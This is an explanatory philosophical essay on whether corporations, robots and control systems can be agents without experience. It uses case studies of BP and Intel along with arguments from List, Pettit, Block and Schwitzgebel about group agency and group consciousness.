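# Corporate agency without experience: whether corporations and control systems can act without consciousness

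## Agency, experience and group agents

Corporate agency is the capacity of a company to act in its own right, with goals and positions that may differ from those of its owners and employees. Philosophers usually discuss it together with the agency of courts, universities, churches and states, which are also organized bodies that make decisions and carry them out. A creature has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that creature, for example when it feels pain or sees a bright light. Many philosophers now accept that corporations are agents, and most who write on the subject doubt that corporations have experience. If both views are right, agency does not require experience. Control systems, which are devices that measure a quantity and act to keep it at a target, might then also be agents without experience.

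The oil company BP is a convenient example. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven men and started a large oil spill. In November 2012, BP announced in a press release that it would plead guilty to 14 criminal charges and pay $4 billion to resolve them (BP, 2012). According to the release, since the accident BP had investigated itself, published the results, begun to carry out all 26 of the investigation's recommendations and created a central organization for safety and operational risk. BP also apologized through its chief executive at the time, Bob Dudley: "We apologize for our role in the accident".

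Some of the feeling behind such words plainly belongs to people. In his *Opening Statement to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations*, two months after the explosion, BP's chief executive, Hayward (2010), told members of Congress that the news of the deaths had left him "personally devastated". The U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* announced the company's plea alongside separate charges against two supervisors on the rig and a former senior executive. Neither Hayward's statement nor the prosecutions show whether BP itself felt anything.

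In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) consider whether a company's expressions of guilt can be its own. They point out that employees are often ashamed of what their company has done, even when they had no part in it. That shame belongs to the employees and doesn't establish whether the company itself feels any.

### What makes something an agent

Researchers in artificial intelligence use the word "agent" broadly. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who define the field as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". This definition does not mention reasons. It covers anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, including a driverless car and, on an undemanding reading, a vending machine.

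The older philosophical sense is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces it back to Aristotle and Hume and credits its modern form to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who wrote in the 1950s and 1960s. On this conception, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which roughly means acting for a reason. In Davidson's early version, the reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Unintentional acts also count as actions, but only because they derive from intentional ones. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is something you did, even though you only meant to turn on the light.

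In its plea over the accident itself, BP admitted negligence in the misreading of a pressure test on the rig, but no intention to spill oil. On Davidson's account, the spill could still be BP's action if it resulted from something BP did intentionally. It is disputed whether a company can act intentionally. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the necessary beliefs and desires. This condition excludes dogs but perhaps not companies, since they issue statements.

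Most of the recent debate about corporations works with a definition that List and Philip Pettit set out in their 2011 book on group agency. It keeps Davidson's beliefs and desires and drops the demand for language. An agent is a system that has

- representational states, or "beliefs", which encode how things are;
- motivational states, or "desires", which encode how the system would have things be;
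- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those desires and in line with those beliefs.

In List's example, he believes that there is tea in the kitchen, desires tea, and goes to the kitchen to get some. The definition is functional because it identifies each state by its role in producing behaviour, whatever the state is made of. People, chimpanzees and bats satisfy it, and robots can. Even a thermostat arguably does in a very basic sense, though List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, sees little gain in describing it as an agent when a simple mechanical explanation is available.

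List also deliberately leaves experience out of the definition. He concedes that one could write consciousness into the meaning of "agent". Every agent would then be conscious by definition, but nobody would have learned anything, and the concept would be less useful to scientists who model firms or animals as agents. One of his critics, Leffler, reserves the term "standard agent" in *Zombies Incorporated* for an entity with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being, and argues that corporations are not standard agents. Much of the disagreement about corporations is therefore about how much to include in the meaning of "agent". But there is also the question of which of the two concepts matters when we blame a company or consider what we owe it.

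According to Pettit (2023), everyone in the debate at least agrees that an agent is a system whose actions serve some set of goals, which may be fixed or open to change. Below, "agent" has List and Pettit's functional sense. Engineers use the broad sense, and Davidson's sense becomes relevant again where critics of corporate agency insist that real action requires a real mind.

### Group agents, joint action and crowds

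List and Pettit define a group agent as a collective that meets the three conditions above, which are the same for groups as for other agents. Whether a collective meets them depends on how it is organized. The shoppers in a supermarket at a given moment do not meet them, because they have individual plans but no plans as a group. Treating them as a single agent would explain nothing about what goes on in the shop.

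Two people who carry a piano downstairs act together, since they share an aim and each adjusts to the other. Philosophers call this joint agency, and List insists that it is not group agency. We can describe everything the pair does in terms of the two carriers' intentions, without attributing a belief or desire to the pair itself. The same is true of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good.

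A company is different because its goals can diverge from those of its members. Björnsson and Hess illustrate this with Acme, an invented manufacturer of industrial chemicals. Acme has positions, such as that new products are a good way to increase profit, and goals, including being profitable and environmentally responsible. It plans to develop a new product line in an environmentally responsible way. If that turns out to be extremely expensive, we would expect Acme to qualify its environmental commitment. If the product sells unexpectedly well because it is green, we would expect Acme to advertise that. Acme's positions function as beliefs and its goals as desires, and it adjusts its plans to new information much as a person does.

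Some Acme employees share these positions, some reject them, and many have never thought about them. The board may have adopted them by majority vote, with each director voting on what follows from Acme's existing commitments rather than on personal preference. As long as the staff perform the tasks that the policies assign to them, for whatever reasons, Acme pursues its plan. Acme can therefore want X even if no one at Acme wants X. The piano case is different, because there is no joint intention to move the piano if neither carrier intends to move it.

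A group agent may still act partly through joint action, as a company does when its directors draft a strategy together. Its members do not have to agree, since a party or a state can pursue a recognizable policy while its members fight over it. List appeals to the role that group agents play in social science to answer readers who suspect that group agency is only a figure of speech.

### Three things called consciousness

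Self-consciousness is the capacity to represent oneself and one's own states. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has it, because she has a desire about one of her desires. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this sort of reflection on one's own motives separates persons from other agents. Companies do something that at least resembles it. BP investigated its own conduct, and the findings changed how it drills. Björnsson and Hess note that a company like Acme will have positions about its own commitments, options and capacities.

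Access consciousness, or awareness, is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. Which facts the FBI is aware of in an investigation, for example, depends on what the bureau explicitly holds to be true and can retrieve and report. List extends the point to attention, since an organization struck by scandal may turn its attention to the problem and adopt a new code of conduct. He also playfully compares his university's vacation to sleep, because its offices close, its email servers send automatic replies, and only an emergency will "wake" it. He claims that awareness is a matter of function, that an outside observer can test for it, and that group agents really have it.

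Phenomenal consciousness is different in kind. A machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones responds to red, but it may do so without anything looking red to it. When a person sorts them, the ripe ones also look red to that person. The standard test comes from *What is it like to be a bat?* (Nagel 1974). On Nagel's account, an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". The word "for" especially matters when we apply the test to groups. There is certainly something it is like to work at BP, and perhaps a feeling of unity that comes with belonging to a close team, but people have those experiences. BP meets the test only if there is something it is like for BP itself.

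Much confusion about corporate consciousness comes from conflating self-monitoring and access to information with experience. A company may monitor itself and have excellent access to its own records without experiencing anything. Nagel warned that no functional description captures experience, because the same description could fit an automaton that behaved like a person but experienced nothing.

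### Zombies, materialism and bridge principles

Philosophers have turned Nagel's automaton into a standard thought experiment about zombies, beings that function exactly as ordinary humans do, awareness included, but have no experience. Nobody claims that zombies exist. List, following David Chalmers, argues that the idea contains no contradiction, and that this is enough to show that the facts about experience go beyond the facts about function. Others accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They think the apparent gap is at least partly between two sets of concepts we use, not between two sets of facts.

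A corporation would be at most what Leffler calls a zombie agent, a system that behaves as an agent does but has no experience. It is not a zombie in the strict sense, because it does not duplicate the workings of a human being or anything else we know to be conscious. One can hold that zombies are impossible and still think that companies act and feel nothing, because the claim that a perfect duplicate could lack experience is much stronger than the claim that an agent could.

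Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A belief that it is raining is whatever state typically arises from signs of rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. List is a functionalist about belief and desire but does not extend the view to experience, so he can count companies as agents without deciding what, if anything, they feel. Someone who does extend it to experience has to take the possibility of a conscious corporation more seriously, because a company that performed the right functions would have the experience.

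Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is made of matter and determined by matter and its organization. This view alone does not settle whether companies have experience. Companies consist of people, buildings and equipment, which are as material as neurons, so a materialist still has to say which arrangements of matter have experience. Some materialists, most famously Daniel Dennett, reply that once we have explained how a system functions, nothing is left to explain, and that experience as something beyond this functioning is a powerful illusion. Other materialists hold that experience is real and that the functional facts necessarily determine it. Chalmers, who is not a materialist, thinks that a law of nature links function and experience, and that this law could have been different.

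Anyone who accepts that experience is real and depends on how a system is organized needs what List calls a bridge principle, a rule stating which physical or functional conditions go with experience. The principle may state necessary conditions, sufficient conditions or both, or it may make experience a matter of degree. The choice of principle can settle whether corporations have experience. If experience occurs wherever there is agency, then companies have it, and so does any thermostat that counts as an agent. A principle that limits experience to systems with a living brain like a mammal's excludes companies, but it might also exclude an intelligent alien with a different biology, and it doesn't explain why brains should be special.

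List proposes that we check a principle against clear cases before we trust it on unclear ones. It should systematically imply that humans, chimpanzees and dogs have experience and that tables, chairs and combustion engines do not, and it should contradict our ordinary judgements only in marginal cases and for good reason. That seems sensible, but it relies heavily on intuition from the start, which someone who suspects that our intuitions about large and unfamiliar systems are poor may not accept.

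This debate has produced three views of the corporation. List argues that corporations are agents but have no experience, though he calls his argument tentative because it rests on a disputed theory of consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, some large groups, such as the United States, probably do have experience. The third view is that nothing without experience is truly an agent, and that a corporation only mimics one. Leffler defends this view for agents of the standard kind.

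## The view that corporations are agents and feel nothing

The blog post *Agency without consciousness* argues that agency does not require experience, because corporations are agents and have no experience. Thermostats and self-driving cars are weaker examples because people disagree about whether they are agents. A thermostat may be too simple. A self-driving car does much more, but one can reasonably object that it only carries out the goals of its engineers and passengers. A large corporation, by contrast, pursues goals for decades, plans centrally, reviews its own performance and models its place in a market.

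The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny a premise. Leffler denies the first, that corporations are agents, and Schwitzgebel denies the second, that they feel nothing. Defenders of the argument have focused mostly on the first premise, which leaves open whether corporations feel anything. List argues separately for the second, using a theory that ties consciousness to the integration of information.

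### Firms in economic theory

List supports the first premise with what he calls an indispensability argument. Economists often predict how a firm will set its prices by treating it as a single decision-maker with preferences and information, and game theorists treat competing firms as players. The argument's own first premise is the empirical claim that our best theories of some social phenomena, such as the behaviour of firms in markets, attribute beliefs and desires in the functional sense to collectives. List adds that corporations often fit the economist's model of a rational agent better than most human beings do.

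List then applies W. V. Quine's account of ontological commitment, on which a theory is committed to whatever has to exist for the theory to be true. If economists explain a price cut by what the firm wanted and expected, their theory is committed to a firm that wants and expects things. His second premise is that we should take the commitments of our best scientific theories at face value unless we have a reason not to. He concludes that we should accept that group agents exist, with the same proviso.

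However, not all economists treat the firm as a unit. In an influential 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction that links contracts among individuals, and they warned against thinking of organizations as persons with motives. Economists who follow them explain a company's conduct by the incentives of its managers, shareholders and creditors. Their approach may well be the better theory of executive pay. List can accept that, because his premise requires only that the unitary model be the best theory of something.

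The second premise is more vulnerable. Astronomers can calculate an orbit by treating a planet as a point, without concluding that planets have no size, and can put the real size back in when they need more accuracy. An economist could regard the profit-maximizing firm as a similar simplification. If economists could replace "the firm expects" with a list of what each member expects, and lose nothing, group agents would be a convenient shorthand. The term "indispensability" implies that they can't do this, but the argument as stated doesn't show it. List recognizes that a realist also has to open the "black box" of the organization and explain how its members' views combine.

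### Three directors and an inconsistent board

Suppose three directors, A, B and C, have to decide whether their company should build a factory. They agree that it should build only if three propositions are all true: demand for the product will last (P), the company can afford the factory (Q), and the factory will be ready in time (R). They hold the following views.

| | P | Q | R | P, Q and R are all true |
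|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. A expects the factory to be late, B thinks it costs too much and C doubts the demand, so each has a good reason to reject the claim that P, Q and R are all true. But if the board adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself, because it accepts P, Q and R by two votes to one each and unanimously rejects the claim that all three are true.

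Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If ten directors vote on ten propositions and each director rejects a different one, every proposition passes nine to one, but no director accepts all ten.

An opinion pollster could publish these results as they are, but a company has to act on its positions, and its staff can't both order the steel and not order it. The board therefore has to depart from the majority on at least one question. If it lets the votes on P, Q and R decide, the company will build a factory that every director opposes. If it votes only on the conjunction, it will reject the factory, but if it also wants a position on each of the three propositions, it will have to reject one that most members accept.

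The order of the votes can matter as well. Suppose the board accepts P in January and Q in March, and votes against the factory in April because not all three propositions are true. In June it has to take a position on R. Two of the three directors accept R, but the company's earlier commitments imply that R is false. If the same board had voted on R before April, it would have committed itself to the factory. So to work out the company's position on R, we need to know its procedures and what it has already decided, as well as its directors' opinions about R.

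In 2002, List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. They considered procedures that

- work for every combination of consistent individual views;
- give every member equal weight;
- decide every proposition in the same way, looking only at the members' views on that proposition.

If the agenda contains two independent propositions and their conjunction, no such procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of positions. A group that wants to be consistent has to relax one of these conditions. For example, it might let earlier decisions constrain later ones, which violates the third condition.

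A company might also let one person decide everything. This gives up equal weight, and the company's view can then be that person's view. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every company is an agent distinct from its members. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations are intelligent agents by the standard textbook definition in artificial intelligence, but he thinks the agency of a tiny corporation is effectively indistinguishable from that of its creators. For a large corporation, he points to Apple, which couldn't have dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 if the two were the same agent. That seems right, though the example doesn't distinguish Apple from the senior managers who prevailed over Jobs.

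### Whether only the members act

Someone might accept all of this and still object that only the members act, because directors raise their hands, builders pour concrete, and nothing happens at the company unless some person does something. List and Pettit agree that the members' attitudes and actions, and the way the members are organized, determine everything about the group. But they deny that the group's view on a particular proposition is determined by the members' views on it. Anyone who predicted the company's June position by asking the directors about R would get it wrong. The company's position is much easier to predict if we treat the company as having commitments that it tries to keep consistent.

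Lars Moen takes the objection further in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), arguing that realists about group agents overlook strategic voting. Suppose, in the factory case, that the votes on P, Q and R settle the matter and that A badly wants to stop the factory. A believes that demand will last but votes against P anyway. P now loses by two votes to one, and the company doesn't build. An observer who treats the company as an agent will say that it came to doubt the demand for its product. But most of its directors have no such doubt, and P lost only because A voted strategically. Moen concludes that we understand such groups better if we eliminate group agency from our explanations.

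His objection explains well how the company arrived at its position, but it is less persuasive about what happens next. The sales department will plan for falling demand, and the finance department will tell lenders to expect it, although neither knows anything about A's tactics. To explain what they do, we need the company's official position on P, which plays the role of a belief however the company came to have it. But the official position alone doesn't explain why the company might suddenly reverse itself when A retires.

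Peter French had earlier proposed an account of how one event can be both a person's act and a company's. In a 1979 article and a 1984 book, he argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organizational chart that sets out positions and levels of authority, and rules for recognizing a decision as the corporation's own. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as who has to vote or sign, and others concern the company's basic policies. French holds that when people in the right positions follow the right procedure and their decision carries out company policy, the corporation has acted intentionally, for corporate reasons. One of his examples is a vote by executives on whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. The executives may have private motives, but Gulf's reasons are the ones that connect the decision to its policies.

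French's account separates corporate acts from things employees merely do at work. A cashier who steals from the till is not carrying out a corporate decision. But the account depends heavily on what counts as policy. If only written policy counts, a company could issue a rule against price-fixing, reward price-fixing for years, and truthfully claim that it never fixed a price. To avoid this, a defender of French would have to count established practice as policy too. Nothing in the account requires the corporation to feel anything.

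### Intel leaves the memory business

Intel's exit from memory chips in the 1980s is a good test of whether corporations have the capacities that the post attributes to them. Robert Burgelman of Stanford's business school studied the exit closely and taught with Andrew Grove, one of Intel's leaders at the time. The historian Christophe Lécuyer has since qualified part of Burgelman's account.

Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968. Its most important early product was the DRAM, a memory chip that needs constant refreshing to hold its data. After a Japanese calculator company approached it for custom chips, Intel also developed the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. By the early 1980s, Japanese manufacturers were turning DRAMs into a commodity and making them more cheaply than Intel.

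Intel divided its manufacturing capacity among its products by the rule "maximize margin per wafer", Burgelman says in an interview on the podcast site Metacast. A wafer is the slice of silicon on which a factory makes chips. When capacity was scarce, the product with the widest margin between price and manufacturing cost received more of it. As DRAMs became a commodity, this rule moved capacity from them to microprocessors, but Intel kept up its spending on DRAM research. By Burgelman's account, revenue from logic products, chiefly microprocessors, overtook revenue from memories in 1981, but Grove did not go to Oregon and welcome the staff there to "the mainstream of Intel" until 1985.

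According to Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, Burgelman's 1994 study of the exit claimed that mid-level managers had in effect chosen to leave the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984 by the way they allocated capacity, and that Moore and Grove later endorsed the choice. Lécuyer's own account gives the two executives a larger part. In 1983, Intel could not meet demand for its chips. Eugene Flath and Willard Kauffman, who ran manufacturing, decided with Moore and Grove's support to reserve Intel's factories for the most advanced and profitable products and have Japanese companies make the oldest ones. By 1984, DRAMs made up only 5% of Intel's sales. That November, Moore and Grove decided not to put a newly engineered DRAM into production, and a year later they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAMs. Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision*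 (2005) also describes top management as facing the decision at the end of 1984.

On both accounts, Intel shifted factory capacity away from DRAMs before its executives decided to leave the business. If Burgelman's 1994 claim is right, a production rule took Intel most of the way to that exit. Lécuyer's version makes it easier to attribute the exit to a few named people's choices, but the 1983 decision was about how to use scarce factories, and nobody had yet asked whether Intel should give up DRAMs.

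This episode supports the argument for corporate agency less than it first appears to. A rule that shifts capacity towards the highest margin responds to a measurement in a fixed way, much as a thermostat does. Burgelman told Metacast that he regards Intel in this period as an ecological system, in which one species of product declined while another rose. We explain changes in an ecological system, such as a meadow, without attributing beliefs to it. Burgelman's theory, one of the best-known explanations of the exit, does not treat Intel as a single decision-maker until Grove imposes a direction on it, and in this respect it counts against List's first premise.

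Kuipers suggests a possible reply when he describes Apple's decision to fire Jobs as both a political process among managers and the mechanism by which the corporation decided. He compares it to the competition between excitation and inhibition in a brain that ends with one neuron becoming active. The whole can therefore be an agent even if its parts compete, as long as the result of the competition guides the whole. Intel clearly met this condition after 1985, when its research, factories and sales all followed the new direction. It is doubtful that Intel met it in the preceding years, when production changed direction but research spending did not.

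The evidence for the four capacities is uneven. Intel had a goal that outlasted its products. Lécuyer describes a strategy of being first to market with complex chips, charging high prices while nobody else could make them, and moving on once imitators drove the price down. That strategy took Intel into DRAMs and also gave it a reason to leave. But Moore was there throughout, and the goal could have been his rather than the company's. A goal that survived a complete change of leadership would be better evidence that it belonged to the company.

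Intel's central planning is easiest to see after the exit. Moore and Grove made Intel the sole supplier of its next processor, the 386, against industry custom. They also told the new head of manufacturing, Craig Barrett, to halve manufacturing costs in 1985 and again in 1986. By Lécuyer's count, Intel shut eight factories and dismissed nearly 5,000 operators, more than a fifth of its workforce. It still lost about $200 million in 1986, or $173 million according to Rumelt in *Intel's Fall From Grace*.

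Intel reviewed its own performance too, though slowly. In 1980, Moore learned from IBM that Intel's yields, the proportion of its chips that were usable, were far too low. Intel began making improvements across its factories, and by mid-1984 it had doubled its yields to about 50%, but its equipment was still in use only about a fifth of the time. In late 1984 and 1985, Moore and Grove replaced the heads of manufacturing and began a much deeper reform. Intel seems to have compared its results with a standard and changed its methods when the results fell short, which is what self-review requires.

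Intel's picture of itself was partly wrong, which supports the claim that Intel modelled itself, since a company can misrepresent itself only if it represents itself. Burgelman (1991) reports in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that the company had historically viewed itself as "the DRAM company". Grove recalls, in a passage of his book that Commoncog reproduces, that ten years into the business Intel "still stood for memories". If Burgelman's revenue figures are right, this picture was out of date for about four years.

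But it is hard to tell how large the error was, or whose it was. Lécuyer puts microprocessors at about a third of Intel's sales in the mid-1980s and identifies EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power, as its most profitable line. Intel was hardly a DRAM company by then, but it was still partly a memory company. One could also say that the outdated picture belonged to Intel's managers and engineers, not to Intel itself. On the functional definition, this depends on whether the picture guided what the company did. It had no influence on the allocation rule, but it probably helped keep the DRAM research budget high. Intel's self-model therefore seems to have controlled only part of the company, which is much less unity than we usually expect in a person.

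### What a company can be aware of

Intel's slowness also helps show what awareness means in a company. List thinks group agents even have a kind of perception. They get information through their members and procedures, much as we get it through our senses. They can be sensitive to some features of their environment but not others, just as humans can't hear sounds above a certain frequency.

In the early 1980s, the American manager of Intel's sales office in Tokyo knew that Japanese factories had higher yields, and he campaigned for the company to respond. "Nobody believed him, including me," Flath later told an interviewer whom Lécuyer cites. The company did not hold the information as a position or plan on the basis of it. List's standard for the FBI requires the organization itself to hold a fact explicitly, and by that standard Intel was not yet aware of how far behind it was. From the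 autumn of 1983, its engineers inspected Japanese plants as possible suppliers and found yields of around 90%. By 1985, the weakness of its factories was the company's chief concern, and Intel had become aware of what its Tokyo manager had known for years.

Conversely, a company's database may hold an item that anyone can retrieve but no employee has in mind. Kuipers notes that a corporation stores some of its knowledge in documents and databases, although he thinks most of it is in the minds and skills of its people. A company's awareness therefore only partly overlaps with that of its members.

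Feelings do not seem to pass from members to the company as information does. According to an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (1996), the earliest hints that Intel should leave the DRAM market came from managers who returned from Japan feeling that people there had derided them. Any embarrassment was the managers' own, like the shame of employees whose company has done wrong, but Intel could still use what they had learned.

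Deborah Tollefsen builds this division into her account of agency. As List reports, she argued in a 2015 book that an intentional agent needs access consciousness but that "phenomenal consciousness is not required for agency". She points out that if we define agency to include consciousness, we exclude groups before looking at any of them. Her requirement is stricter than List's own definition, which has no access condition. Thomas Szanto also defends group agency without group-level experience. Raimo Tuomela, whom List quotes, grants groups less. He thinks that they have no phenomenal features because they have no bodies, and that their beliefs and intentions are only derived. Critics develop this last point into the charge that corporations borrow their members' minds.

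The rationale for Tollefsen's position is that an agent acting for a reason must be able to use the relevant information when it decides what to do, and it is hard to see what a feeling would add to that. A critic can answer that in humans this ability nearly always occurs together with feeling, so we have little idea whether the ability would be enough on its own. Corporations show that it is enough only if we have already agreed that they feel nothing.

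Kuipers agrees that corporations are probably not conscious in any meaningful sense. He also denies that they have imagination, which he defines as the ability to envision a state of affairs that doesn't yet exist. That denial is hard to reconcile with his claim that corporations make plans, because a plan describes such a state of affairs. His example is the way Jobs envisioned new products, so he seems to mean inventive design, which committees are notoriously bad at.

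### Pettit's coawareness

Pettit's view resembles Tollefsen's, but he draws a different conclusion about consciousness. In *Consciousness Incorporated*, Pettit (2018) sets phenomenal consciousness aside and asks what other kind of consciousness a group might have. His example is a simple robot that rights fallen objects. The robot registers that an object has fallen, has the goal of keeping objects upright, and acts accordingly, so it is an agent in the functional sense.

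A robot that responds to a fallen object moves because its internal state causes it to, without considering the fallen object as a reason to do anything. A person who sees a chair lying on its side can think about that fact, take it as a reason to pick the chair up, and wonder whether someone left it there to dry. Pettit calls this further capacity coawareness, meaning awareness of the content of one's own attitude as a reason to respond.

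The board in the factory example needs something like this. Once it has accepted P and Q and rejected the factory, it can't deal with R by counting votes. It has to look at its own commitments, notice that they conflict with what most directors now think, and decide which to give up. List and Pettit describe a procedure for this, in which a group takes a straw vote on each new proposition, checks the result against its earlier positions and decides what to revise. A group that follows this procedure treats what it already believes as a reason for or against believing something else. Intel's allocation rule did not do this, and in that respect it was much closer to the robot. Moore and Grove did so on Intel's behalf in November 1984, when they took the company's defeat in DRAMs as a reason to cancel a chip that its engineers had already developed.

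List holds that a state can be fully available for reasoning and report while there is nothing it is like to be in it, but Pettit holds that this access already makes a state like something. On his view, a company that is coaware of its reasons has a sort of consciousness, and it would be misleading to say flatly that there is nothing it is like to be that company. Schwitzgebel's *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) describes this as a mild form of group consciousness, which Pettit hopes will interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel also finds it unclear what exactly Pettit is committed to on phenomenal consciousness in groups.

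Pettit could mean "like something" in either of two senses. If he means only that a state is available to the company as a reason, he and List agree about what companies can do and mostly disagree about what to call it. If he means it in Nagel's sense, he is attributing experience to companies, and they can no longer serve as examples of agency without it. The first reading fits better with his decision to set phenomenal consciousness aside. On that reading, he supports the premise that corporations are agents and leaves open whether they feel anything. His robot acts without even coawareness, so it may be a simpler example of an agent without consciousness than any corporation, at least for those willing to call it an agent.

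## The view that some large groups are probably conscious

Pettit can set experience aside because he is interested in how groups respond to reasons. Functionalists about experience can't, because if experience depends only on how a system functions, then enough people organized in the right way should have experiences as a group. In *The China Brain*, Block (1978) treated this consequence as a reason to doubt functionalism.

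### A nation organized like a brain

Block first imagines a robot with a body like yours and a hollow head. Signals from its sense organs turn on lights inside the head, and buttons there control its movements. A crew of little men presses the buttons, following a machine table that gives the output and the next state for every combination of current state and input. Each man is responsible for one entry. One man, for example, waits until a card on the wall reads G and a particular light comes on, then presses a particular button and changes the card to M. He doesn't need to know what the button does. If the table describes you adequately, the robot will react to everything as you would.

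In the second version, the people of China replace the little men and, for an hour, do what your brain does. Block chose China because it had a billion inhabitants, which he thought might be enough. Each person has a two-way radio linked to other people and to the robot's body, and satellites display the letter that used to be on the card.

According to functionalism, the whole system then has your mental states, including any pain you would feel. Block doubts that this system experiences anything. Functionalists had accused their opponents of chauvinism, because anyone who identifies pain with a type of brain state has to deny that creatures without brains can feel pain. Block accuses functionalists of liberalism, his name for the opposite mistake of attributing minds to things that have none.

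The system would be very slow, but Block doesn't think this matters, because we might one day meet intelligent beings who seem almost motionless until we film them and speed up the film. Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a more serious problem, which is the number of people needed. They tried to show that an adequate simulation of a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30 million little men (Sayan 1987, *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*). If they are right, a billion people with radios could not reproduce a mind, and our conviction that they would feel nothing as a group is no evidence against functionalism.

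Even if Block's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that real nations lack experience, since a theory other than functionalism might attribute it to them. A functionalist could also accept that Block's imaginary China would feel pain but deny that the actual China does, because no actual country carries out a person's machine table.

### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, makes a claim about an actual country. He addresses materialists, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

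1. Rabbits have experience.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would have experience, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind have scattered bodies or consist of smaller animals, so a scattered group can have experience.
4. Since rabbits have experience, a scattered group doesn't need human intelligence to have it.
5. The United States is a scattered group, and it has the features that materialists usually take to indicate experience at least as fully as a rabbit does.
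6. So if materialism is true, the United States probably has experience.

The third step relies on two invented species. The first, supersquids, live in the oceans of a planet near Sirius and are as intelligent as we are. Each has a brain spread among its thousand tentacles. Its nerves carry light, which travels so fast that a supersquid can detach its limbs and send them far across the sea while still thinking as a single animal. Supersquids write about their emotions and dreams, and a few of their philosophers doubt that creatures with chemical nerves could be conscious.

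Schwitzgebel imagines antheads, animals that look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps in place of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, and none comes close to human intelligence. Together they make up an animal that learns our language, takes jobs in our companies and loves Shakespeare, although it thinks about ten times more slowly than we do. Schwitzgebel expects that if antheads lived among us, ordinary people would all regard them as conscious. He rejects as poorly supported the principle that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts. That principle would imply that antheads are not conscious if their insects are.

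Most of us hesitate to treat a scattered thing as a single being. Schwitzgebel calls this hesitation "contiguism" and thinks the supersquid example shows that it is a prejudice. He also imagines supersquid relatives called squidbits, which are about as intelligent as rabbits and escape predators by throwing off their limbs in all directions. He argues that whatever justifies us in attributing experience to rabbits would justify the supersquids in attributing it to squidbits.

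### The country's credentials

Schwitzgebel applies this to the United States by asking us to look at it as a planet-sized alien might, as one diffuse thing that consumes bananas and cars and has touched the Moon. He then asks what materialists think is special about brains. They usually mention complex information processing, flexible pursuit of goals and some ability to monitor and represent oneself.

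He finds all of these in the United States. When al-Qaeda attacked New York, the country responded through many branches of government and the population at large. Its army goes around mountains, and the country watches space for dangerous asteroids. It monitors itself, since the Pentagon keeps track of the army and of its own actions, and the Census Bureau counts the residents. It also reports on itself. The State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs, and anyone can find out the approximate unemployment rate. But the country can't report how many foreign spies have infiltrated the CIA, just as people can report some of their internal states and not others.

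Schwitzgebel roughly compares information exchange in the United States with that in a human brain. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in the eye. Most of what they see is the work of other people or of their own past selves. If even one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation counts as communication between people, the United States also has 100 trillion connections.

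The calculation overstates how much information people exchange. A neuron's signal directly affects whether another neuron will fire. Someone who looks at a wall painted ten years ago receives light from it, but the painter has not told them anything, and the light usually has no further effect. Schwitzgebel replies that people ignore most of what reaches their eyes, and that much of what neurons exchange also has no further effect. But he accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge computer download presumably feels like nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on how the country organizes its information, which is much harder to measure.

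### Shared feelings and a separate stream

Schwitzgebel's blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* distinguishes several things people can mean when they say that a group feels something, according to how much each meaning commits us to. When we say that an audience was alarmed because an actor collapsed on stage, we usually mean only that most people in the audience were alarmed. Nearly everyone accepts group feelings in this sense.

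A more ambitious view counts an organized pattern of individuals' states as the group's own. Schwitzgebel attributes this view to Pettit, at least tentatively. In a case like that of the three directors, no member believes that P, Q and R are all true, but on this view the group may consciously believe it if the right members accept it on the group's behalf. Schwitzgebel suspects that this adds little. If the members have all the experience there is, and we only have a rule for crediting some of it to the group, then only individual people feel anything.

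Schwitzgebel's own claim about the United States is much stronger. On his view, a group of 300 million people would have 300 million streams of experience plus one more belonging to the group. The extra stream might contain experiences that no member has. He suggests the country could consciously enforce an embargo, but he doesn't claim to know what that would feel like. *What it might be like to be a group agent* likewise concludes that a group's experience would probably differ substantially from that of its members.

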